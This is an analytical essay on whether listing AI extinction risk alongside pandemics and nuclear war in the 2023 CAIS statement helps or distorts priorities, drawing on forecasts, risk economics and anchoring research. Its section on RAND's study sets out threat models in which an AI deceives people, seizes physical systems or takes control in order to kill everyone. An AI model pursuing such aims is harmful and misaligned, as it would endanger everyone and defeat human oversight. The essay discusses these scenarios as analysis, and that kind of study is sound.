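# Does grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war in risk statements help or distort priorities?

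## What does the 2023 statement say, and what would it mean for it to help or distort?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives. It called for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is the best-known example of a joint-risk statement, a public statement that names several large dangers together and asks for priority for one or all of them.

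People disagree about whether placing different dangers in one list or category improves or worsens priorities. Few researchers have tested this directly. Much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as experiments on how people estimate risks and divide money, or the history of governments that managed different kinds of danger together.

### The text and its origin

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The list of signatories begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI developers also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did some people who had spent their careers on other dangers, including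 Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The number of signatories later passed 500, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the Center's director.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian parliamentarians that he "initiated" the statement. While at the University of Cambridge, he had proposed using a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits the Center with writing the text. Both accounts could be true if Krueger proposed the format and the Center chose the wording, but it remains unclear who picked pandemics and nuclear war.

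The organisers had seen a longer letter attract few signatures from people at the leading AI companies. That letter, from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, and more than 1,000 people signed it. Hendrycks told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". The Fortune journalist David Meyer (2023) was more critical in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. He thought the new statement's lack of detail had attracted the company leaders because it committed them to nothing.

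In a short preamble, the Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The statement was meant to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when people know it and also know that the others know it. A researcher who worries in private and assumes that colleagues would laugh has a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of eminent names weakens that reason. Krueger testified that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had only spoken privately.

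Grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war hardly matters for breaking the taboo, since a statement about AI alone could have done that just as well. But the word "priority" concerns what should get money and attention, and the signatories explained it by pointing to those two other dangers.

### Why pandemics and nuclear war, and why not climate change

Hendrycks gave a separate reason for each comparison in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb. He added that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that future AI systems needed "the same level of effort". He also said that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that AI institutions should exist before they are needed.

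These reasons are mostly about how to respond. Someone could accept all of them and still think extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than another pandemic. The exception is the phrase about the same level of effort, which is a claim about resources and is stronger than anything in the 22-word statement.

The Center did not explain in the preamble or the press release why the statement omits climate change. Supporters online guessed that AI resembles biological and nuclear risks in having fewer actors and more abrupt outcomes than climate change, that mentioning climate would have drawn attacks from both American political parties, and that many possible signatories would have balked at ranking AI with climate change. Among critics, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) remarked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that catastrophic climate change, which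 the signatories did not mention, had very likely already begun. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the statement anyway. When Meyer asked whether this might draw attention away from the climate cause, McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped to see at least one of these challenges met in time.

### What the sentence commits its signatories to

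Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale that falls short of extinction. A war that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe in this sense, and the survivors would make it something other than extinction. A scientist at the RAND research institute, writing in Scientific American, held to the same line when his team set out to work out how an AI could kill everyone: global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. (The team looked at how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change to do it, and found that this would be very hard, though not impossible. So the dangers on the list can also be routes to one another.)

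The statement uses "extinction" for AI but only "societal-scale" for pandemics and nuclear war, a term that covers catastrophes as well as extinction. It therefore compares the worst outcome of AI with the whole range of outcomes of the other two dangers. A reader can resolve the mismatch by concluding either that all three threaten extinction or that AI is roughly the same kind of danger as a pandemic.

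At least one signatory, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all, as he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* two days after the statement was published. He had looked at the comparison, thought that he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and signed. Once he saw how others took the sentence, he thought it made AI sound too much like an extinction risk. He concluded that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and that he should learn not to sign group statements. A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, had the opposite complaint, that the sentence made AI sound too much like the lesser dangers. This commenter held that nuclear war cannot cause extinction (a contested claim) and so does not belong alongside AI.

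The word "alongside" does not imply equal probability or equal funding. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in three can both sign. A government that spent a tenth as much on AI risk as on pandemics could accurately say it had made AI a priority alongside them. Krueger has since gone much further than the statement. Krueger (2026) is titled *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, and he told the Canadian parliamentarians that AI should be every nation's number one foreign policy priority.

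The statement supplies a reference class, the set of cases to which people compare a new case in order to judge it. An insurer, for example, judges a new driver by the accident record of drivers of the same age. Human extinction by AI has no such record, so a person's judgment of it depends heavily on which cases come to mind. Someone who thinks first of electricity and the personal computer will recall technologies that frightened people and killed comparatively few. Nuclear weapons and pandemics instead bring to mind dangers that have killed on a large scale and that states already plan for. The signatories offered this second set and, having only 22 words, gave no argument for it. There may be a good argument, but a reader who adopts the comparison from the statement alone has not yet seen it.

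### From "alongside" to "on a par"

The Center was among the first to equate the risks. It headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which leaves out pandemics and replaces a claim about priority with one about size. Reporters made similar changes the same day. Roose wrote that industry leaders wanted AI considered a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", and Malay Mail (2023) reported that the signatories urged policymakers to equate the risks. In Fortune, Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (2023) described threats to humanity's survival "on par with" the other two. Business Insider ran Gendron's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (2023), which the Center lists in its newsroom. TIME ran *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say*. By the next day, a sceptical column in the Independent,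 Griffin's *The real reason companies are warning* (2023), said the companies were warning that AI "is as bad as nuclear war".

These versions differ from the original and from each other. Roose's wording is still about how to treat the risk. "As risky" covers both probability and harm, while "as bad" most naturally means harm alone. A person could believe any one of the three and reject the other two.

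Some critics questioned equating AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked whether extinction from AI was "equally pressing", at a time when people were still dying of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. A critic quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* objected to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", although the statement doesn't mention climate change. That slip is weak evidence that people remember such a list as a general class of very bad things and fill in the examples themselves.

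The press record is good evidence of how journalists and the organisers restated the sentence, but not of what the public came to believe. Polls that presented the wording to ordinary respondents are more useful for that.

### A test for "help" and "distort"

To say that grouping distorts priorities, one needs some idea of what undistorted priorities would be. A standard answer in the economics of risk starts from the marginal return, the harm prevented by the next unit of money or effort spent on a risk. It has three factors:

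marginal return = *p* × *s* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability of the event over some fixed period, *s* is its severity, and *r* is the share of the product *p* × *s* that the next unit of spending would remove. A risk deserves more resources when *p* × *s* × *r* is higher for it than for the alternatives.

The third factor is easy to forget, and it can reverse the order. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A second has a 20% chance of killing 50 million, an expected loss of 10 million, or one-eighth as many. If the next billion dollars would remove either 0.01% of the first risk or 0.2% of the second, it would save 8,000 expected lives if spent on the first and 20,000 if spent on the second, so it should go to the second. Returns usually fall as spending rises, because the cheap and effective measures come first. Once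 *r* for the second risk has dropped below 0.08%, the next billion should go to the first.

People who accept the rule can still disagree about *s* and *r*. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will give extinction a far higher *s* than someone who counts only people now alive, and some people distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. The value of *r* also depends on what the money is spent on. Krueger told the parliamentarians that no amount of investment should be expected to solve the control of superintelligent AI in the foreseeable future, which implies a very low *r* for that kind of research. In the same testimony, he argued that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which would mean a high *r* for that kind of effort. If the RAND team is right that an AI would have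 to work through pathogens or nuclear weapons, some spending on pandemics also lowers the AI risk, and its return should include the reduction in both risks.

In a passage quoted by TIME, Hendrycks responded to worries about competition between risks by writing that societies can manage several at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" That seems right about whole problems, but the rule concerns only where the next dollar or the next hour of a minister's time should go, and his response doesn't settle that.

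With the rule in hand, the test is simple to state. Grouping helps if it moves judgments or spending towards what the rule recommends, compared with where they stood before. It distorts if it moves them away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rule would give AI 10% of a budget for large dangers, that AI now gets 1%, and that a joint-risk statement raises this by 14 percentage points, to 15%. The gap has shrunk from 9 points to 5, so the grouping helped, even though it overshot. If AI had started at 12%, the same rise would have taken it to 26% and widened the gap from 2 points to 16. (Equal gaps in budget share need not mean equal amounts of harm, so a careful version would measure the harm left unprevented.)

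Whether the grouping helps or distorts therefore depends on both the starting point and the target, and people differ widely on the target. Someone who thinks the right share for AI is 2% will see the move from 1% to 15% as a bad distortion, while someone who thinks it is 10% will welcome it, even if they agree on every fact about how the statement affected people. Experiments can measure how far a grouping moves an estimate or a budget, and surveys and accounts can establish the starting point, but the target comes from estimates of *p*, *s* and *r* that specialists dispute.

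The effect of the comparison also depends on how much governments already spend on the other risks. Schneier thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, and called that "a really low bar". If governments already spend too little on pandemics, spending the same amount on AI may also be too little, and taking the money from the pandemic budget would leave pandemics even more underfunded. The list could also improve a reader's beliefs but distort their spending. They might correct an estimate of AI risk that had been far too low, then divide money equally among the three risks because the list names three.

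## Are the three risks alike in the ways that matter for priorities?

Under the rule *p* × *s* × *r*, two dangers should get similar shares of additional funding if they are similarly likely, severe and easy to reduce. Nobody can measure these things directly for human extinction, so people infer them from features they can observe, such as how often a danger has occurred and what has worked against it. AI, pandemics and nuclear war differ considerably on most of those features.

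| Feature | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many, some very large | Two bombs in one war; no exchange between nuclear powers | None with mass deaths |
| Route to extinction | Very unlikely for a natural disease; conceivable for several engineered ones | Famine after smoke blocks sunlight, probably with survivors | Loss of human control, or use of another danger on the list; disputed |
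| Who can cause it | Nature, laboratories, states, perhaps small groups | Nine states | A few leading developers, many users, possibly the systems themselves |
| Warning time | Weeks to months | Minutes after a launch, though a crisis may build for longer | Disputed: from years to almost none |
| Benefits of the technology | Large ones from biology, none from the disease | Electricity and, some would add, deterrence | Very broad |
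| Countermeasures | Vaccines, surveillance, a ban on biological weapons | Deterrence, treaties, hotlines | Testing, monitoring and access controls, all of them young |

Past cases matter most for estimating *p*. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and historians can count many other epidemics before and after it. For nuclear war, forecasters have only the two bombs dropped on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, and otherwise work from near misses and models of escalation. No AI system has caused deaths on anything like the scale of either, so estimates of *p* for AI rest almost entirely on judgment.

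The number of actors affects *r*. A treaty between the United States and Russia can cover most of the world's nuclear warheads. No treaty can stop a virus from jumping from an animal to a person, although vaccines work however the outbreak started. A few AI companies build the strongest models, but others release powerful ones that anyone can download, so an agreement among the leading companies would not cover every powerful model.

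Benefits affect *r* too, because it depends partly on what people give up for safety. Eradicating smallpox takes away nothing people want, whereas slowing AI means forgoing some of the medicine and income it would have produced. The lack of tested countermeasures is harder to interpret. It might mean that the next dollar spent on AI risk is wasted, since nobody knows what works, or unusually valuable, since nobody has yet paid for the cheap and effective measures.

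### The choice of reference class

An insurer that judges a new driver by the accident rate for the driver's age group could just as well use the rate for van owners or for people who live in villages. These rates differ, and probability theory doesn't determine which one is right. This is the reference class problem. Insurers can get around it in practice by checking which class best predicted last year's claims, but nobody can run that check on human extinction.

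The problem is serious even for pandemics, which have the best historical record of the three. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated and debated various risks. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how the teams looked for a base rate of pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries they counted and which death tolls they trusted. Compounded to 2100, that is about 7.5% to 32%, and the most common figures implied 20% to 24%. Most forecasters then adjusted downwards for modern medicine, and the superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was 3.63%.

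The teams disagreed about which biological weapons cases to count. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful attacks, while others wanted to include attempts, or cases in which someone would have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most settled on the strict definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions.

AI belongs to even more classes, and they disagree by more.

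If AI is classed as a weapon, it belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological arms. States have built far more of these weapons than they have used, and none has come close to killing everyone. That record suggests a real chance of catastrophe and a small chance of extinction, and the comparison draws attention to rival governments and arms control.

As a self-spreading agent, AI could be compared with pathogens, which gives the 20% to 24% chance above, before any adjustment, of killing one person in a hundred by 2100. But computer worms also spread themselves. Some have crossed the world in days and disrupted hospitals, with no death toll remotely like an epidemic's. So the same description supports an estimate of one in five or one near zero, depending on whether the thing that spreads is a virus or a program. (Neither class contains anything that can make plans, which is the property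 that worries many AI researchers.)

The third option is to treat AI as a general technology, like the steam engine or electricity. None of these has wiped out humanity, but a count of zero doesn't give a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, estimates the chance that the next case will be a disaster as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of past cases and *k* the number of disasters among them. Suppose someone lists 24 technologies as transformative as electricity. With *k* = 0, the estimate for AI is 1 in 26, or nearly 4%. If the list instead has 10,000 inventions of all kinds, the estimate falls to about 1 in 10,000. The evidence is the same in both cases (nothing has killed everyone yet), and the width of the class makes a difference of almost 400 times. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to write down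 a case in which *k* was 1.

Experts divide along similar lines. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, like other software, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a tool. That view adds a fourth class, the arrival of a more capable species, and many animals died out after humans reached their habitats. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are unreliable, but the correlated beliefs are what one would expect if experts were reasoning from different classes.

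Listing AI with pandemics and nuclear war encourages readers to think of it as a self-spreading agent or a weapon. Someone who already thinks of AI as software will feel that the conclusion is built into the list. I don't think counting more cases can settle this. It is more useful to debate mechanism, for example whether advanced systems will resist being switched off, because people could use the answer to decide which class of risks to compare AI with.

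### Estimates by cause

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. By existential catastrophe he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers were meant to show only "the right order of magnitude".

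The XPT's questions were narrower. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, compared the medians with Ord's figures. The "specialists" below are the tournament's experts on each danger. Their nuclear figure comes from a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

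| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |

Risks on the same list can evidently differ greatly in estimated probability. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war and 1,000 times his estimate for natural pandemics. The word "pandemics" also covers engineered pandemics, which he rated more than 300 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as natural ones. The superforecasters were much less worried overall, but they still rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war and 38 times as likely as extinction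 from engineered pathogens.

For catastrophe, though, the order changes, and the three dangers named in the 2023 statement are roughly the same size. Superforecasters put nuclear war first at 4%, then AI at about 2%, then pathogens of both kinds at 1.8%. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction: about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war, and less than 1% for pathogens. Because the figures are medians, these results are rough. They suggest that most of the difference between AI and the other two risks lies in the step from catastrophe to extinction, for which there is no data.

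So whether the three risks look alike depends largely on *s*. They are comparable if only people now alive count, since most of the expected deaths come from catastrophes that leave survivors, but AI is a far larger risk than the other two if future generations carry great weight.

These numbers are weak evidence. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on pathogens. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of each figure reflects the forecaster's temperament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, although participants had four months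 and cash prizes to persuade each other. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers put extinction from AI at 0.24%, far below the 3% estimate from AI experts as a whole. The way a question is asked can also change the answers enormously, as the institute's separate survey of the public showed.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after they closed on 31 October 2022. Answers to a follow-up question give some idea of how progress since then might change the forecasts. When asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone who now regards such AI as nearly certain by 2070 should probably use the higher numbers, even when following the more sceptical group.

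More recent estimates mostly concern AI alone. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton added that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did compare AI with nuclear war, calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", the reverse of Ord's order. In October, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century but considered both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Because these sources use different definitions and dates, they can't replace the XPT's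 comparison between causes.

Probability alone did not determine where the XPT's participants would put money. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely. But when the survey after the tournament asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. If so, they were using something like *r*, and they gave different risks similar priority for the next dollar for different reasons.

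### Three objections to the analogies

David Moschella, a fellow at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argued in ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* that both of the statement's comparisons mislead. He wrote that a virus is something to contain or eradicate, whereas AI is a valuable tool that people want to use. He added that the authorities had handled COVID-19 badly and were a poor model for overseeing AI. He also argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not primarily a military technology, and that mutual deterrence has long held the nuclear danger in check. He thought climate change was a much better comparison because AI, like fossil fuels, is widely used and brings great benefits, and its harms tend to build up over time, so society can adapt gradually.

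He is right that the benefits differ, and anyone who wants to treat AI like smallpox should answer that objection. But the statement's signatories asked for priority, which is compatible with using the technology. Biology also produces both medicines and weapons, so the contrast between AI and pandemics is less clear. The failures over COVID-19 seem to me a reason to prepare earlier, which is why Hendrycks mentioned pandemics. Deterrence works on governments that fear retaliation, but it would do little about a system that had escaped everyone's control.

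The climate comparison depends on harm arriving slowly, which is disputed. XPT teams who expected sudden change said AI systems might improve themselves. Moschella expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence only after "a very long time, if ever". That was easier to believe in 2023 than in September 2026, when Sam Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that developers were "in unknown waters".

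A second objection is that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued this in *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, cooling the planet and causing crops to fail around the world. The harm would come through long and uncertain chains of consequences, and they thought the same was true of AI, with disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media weakening people's shared sense of reality. They feared that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack would revive the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous.

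The essay makes a good point about severity. Many of the deaths in a large nuclear war could come from famine far from any target, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. In May 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was still asking experts whether a limited nuclear war could stay below the threshold for nuclear winter. So *s* is very uncertain even for nuclear war, the supposedly familiar risk on the list. But nuclear winter begins with a war, over which governments have some control, and preventing the war prevents the winter. Disinformation has no comparable starting event. The analogy fits the gradual harms that the essay describes, but it doesn't settle whether AI could also cause an abrupt one.

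David Manheim, a researcher who works on both biological and AI risk, objected to the comparison with pandemics in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. A pathogen attacks the bodies of its hosts, which change little and which medicine increasingly understands. AI could do harm through computer networks, courts, markets, elections or infrastructure, few of which were designed to withstand it. Efforts to control disease are supported by reporting duties, laboratory standards, an international ban on biological weapons and enormous health budgets. When Manheim wrote, he estimated that the field of AI risk had at most a few thousand people and, optimistically, a few tens of millions of dollars a year. He found no agreed standards and no body to receive incident reports.

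On points of detail, one reader noted that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that immunologists would call their own field well understood. A commenter named Steve thought it was meaningless to ask whether biorisk is a good analogy overall. Two people may have nearly identical anatomy and opposite tastes in films, so whether they are "similar" depends on what someone wants to know. An analogy can therefore hold for one feature without supporting conclusions about others. Manheim accepted some narrow uses, such as the claim that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially. He rejected the broader claim that AI needs regulating the way pathogens do, and insisted that in practice people go from making the narrow claim to making the broad one.

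I think Steve is right about the logic and Manheim is probably right about readers. The 2023 statement makes it especially easy to assume that the three dangers are alike in other ways, because it doesn't name the feature they share. Manheim's contrasts are that AI has a wider range of targets than pandemics, less money and fewer standards. Each of these could be a reason to give AI a higher priority, so the differences alone don't show that it has been overrated.

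### AI as a cause of the other two

The RAND team examined three ways AI could cause human extinction, and two of them were the other dangers on the list, pandemics and nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, explained the findings in Scientific American, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on all three.

- **Nuclear weapons.** AI might contribute to their use if a government put it in the chain of decision, if it deceived the people in charge, or if it gained unauthorised control. The team found no plausible way for this to kill everyone. More than 12,000 warheads would still be too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs.
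- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to total lethality, but something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, and could not rule it out.
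- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate interference with the climate. A few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

In every case, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the means to keep running after its human maintainers had died. The team concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The 2023 statement's list is a little awkward because it omits the danger RAND found most clearly able to kill everyone but includes nuclear war, which RAND found least clearly able to do so.

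The RAND study is limited because three people could examine only the routes they thought of. It also focuses on whether an AI could kill everyone, but an AI might take control first, which could require far fewer deaths. Conquerors have often ruled large populations after killing a small part of them. An AI in control could take as long as it liked to kill the rest, so the survivors in RAND's scenarios would not be safe. The study is therefore decent evidence that a quick extinction is hard to cause, but much weaker evidence about the total risk.

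The links between the risks look stronger for harms short of extinction. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not itself launch a war any time soon but is making it more likely that people will. One of the main fears Axios describes is that AI will help malicious people make biological weapons they could not have made alone.

Because of these links, adding up the separate estimates can count the same event twice. Suppose the probability of extinction is 3% from AI and 1% from engineered pathogens, and 0.6 percentage points of each come from the same event, the release of a pathogen designed by an AI. The sum is 4%, but the chance of extinction from either cause is 3.4%. Something like this may have happened in the XPT. Williams noticed that the biorisk experts gave much higher estimates of overall risk than the superforecasters,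 but fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. She suggests, as one explanation, that the experts were also thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen, which none of the questions on specific pathways covered.

Interaction between the risks can also raise the total risk. The RAND team pointed out that a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids add up to 0.47%, but their median estimate for all causes was 1%. The gap can't be read as a measure of interaction, because medians need not add up and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind.

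For a budget, the overlap between the risks matters more than their total. In the invented example, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA that prevented half of the AI-designed releases would remove 0.3 points of risk. The pandemic office could report those 0.3 points as a 30% cut in its risk, and the AI office could report the same points as a 10% cut. If the offices split the credit and each judged the system only by its own share, both might turn down a purchase worth making. Vermeer's recommendations are largely of this shared kind. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics would all reduce the risk of extinction, whether or not an AI caused it.

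## Does the company a risk is named in change how likely people think it is?

Ord, Hinton and the XPT's forecasters all gave their probabilities in answer to a question, and asking a question differently can change the answers by more than theirs differ. The 2023 statement gives no probability of extinction from AI but lists the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so readers with no firm estimate of their own might base one on that comparison.

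### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a number or example people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants a spinning wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Participants had no reason to think the wheel was informative, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

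Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. A later explanation, which could also be true, is that asking people whether the answer is above, say, 65 makes them think of reasons it might be near 65.

The anchoring effect has replicated well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced a clear effect, larger than in the original study. Results are much weaker when participants see a number but aren't asked to compare anything with it. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no reliable effect when they tested such numbers.

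The 2023 statement is closer to the restaurant than to the wheel. It contains no number and no request to compare sizes. For ordinary anchoring to happen, readers would have to supply the number themselves, perhaps by recalling that another bad pandemic seems quite likely and adjusting down. That is plausible, but the wheel experiment doesn't show that it happens.

A comparison can also carry real information, and then people should move towards it. Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market*, looked for anchoring among people who could see each other's forecasts. Their market, built for an American intelligence research programme, displayed a current probability for each event, which users could change. The researchers expected people to stay too close to the displayed number, so they had half of the roughly 2,550 registrants enter a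 lowest, highest and best estimate before seeing it. The other half could see it from the start.

People who had first committed to an estimate of their own moved towards the market's number once they saw it, and their first changes to the market were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else's. If the display had anchored people, the two groups' changes should have differed. On the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error on which lower is better, first changes averaged 0.60 for those who had made their own estimate first and 0.71 for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Olson and colleagues concluded that the influence of earlier forecasts should not count as a bias here, since it did not harm accuracy and may have improved it.

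The test could have missed a moderate effect, because only 80 people who had to estimate first ever changed a market probability, compared with 145 in the other group. The distinction between informative and uninformative numbers is still useful for the 2023 statement. Hundreds of people, many of them specialists, signed a sentence that puts AI next to nuclear war, which is some evidence about AI. A reader who raises their estimate of the risk for that reason is behaving much like the forecasters in the market. But if the reader would have raised it just as much had the two comparisons been picked at random, the increase is anchoring bias.

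### Assimilation and contrast

When people compare a risk with an example, such as a nuclear war, their judgment of the risk can move towards the example, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from it, which they call contrast.

In 1992, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless produced both effects by having German students think about a recent political scandal. Those students trusted politicians in general less than other students did, but they had more trust in specific politicians who had played no part in the scandal. Schwarz and Bless argued that recalling a disgraced politician changes people's picture of politicians as a group because he belongs to that group. When people judge another politician individually, in their account, the disgraced one isn't part of what is being judged, so he becomes the standard of comparison, and most politicians look honest next to him.

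Under this model, the 2023 statement's effect depends on how people judge AI after reading it. The word "other" in "other societal-scale risks" puts AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. Readers who judge AI as a member of that category would see it as more like those two risks. But readers who have just pictured a nuclear war, and must then rate AI on its own, have a vivid standard in mind, and a danger with no past cases may seem less plausible by comparison.

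The vagueness of the target and the extremity of the example matter as well. In 1983 Paul Herr, Steven Sherman and Russell Fazio asked people to judge animals after thinking about other animals. Judgments of invented animals, about which nobody had firm beliefs, moved towards moderate examples and away from extreme ones. Extinction from AI is about as vague a target as anyone could find, which favours assimilation. Nuclear war is about as extreme an example, which favours contrast. (Many later experiments on priming, the wider field to which this one belongs, have failed to replicate, so the study is a guide to what could happen and a poor one to how much.)

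Suspicion can also produce contrast. Some columnists in 2023 thought the AI companies had a motive for making their products sound powerful. A reader who agrees may discount the comparison so heavily that their estimate of AI risk ends up lower than before. Theory therefore can't settle whether the list raises or lowers estimates, and most people who confidently claim that it inflates fear of AI are assuming assimilation without saying so.

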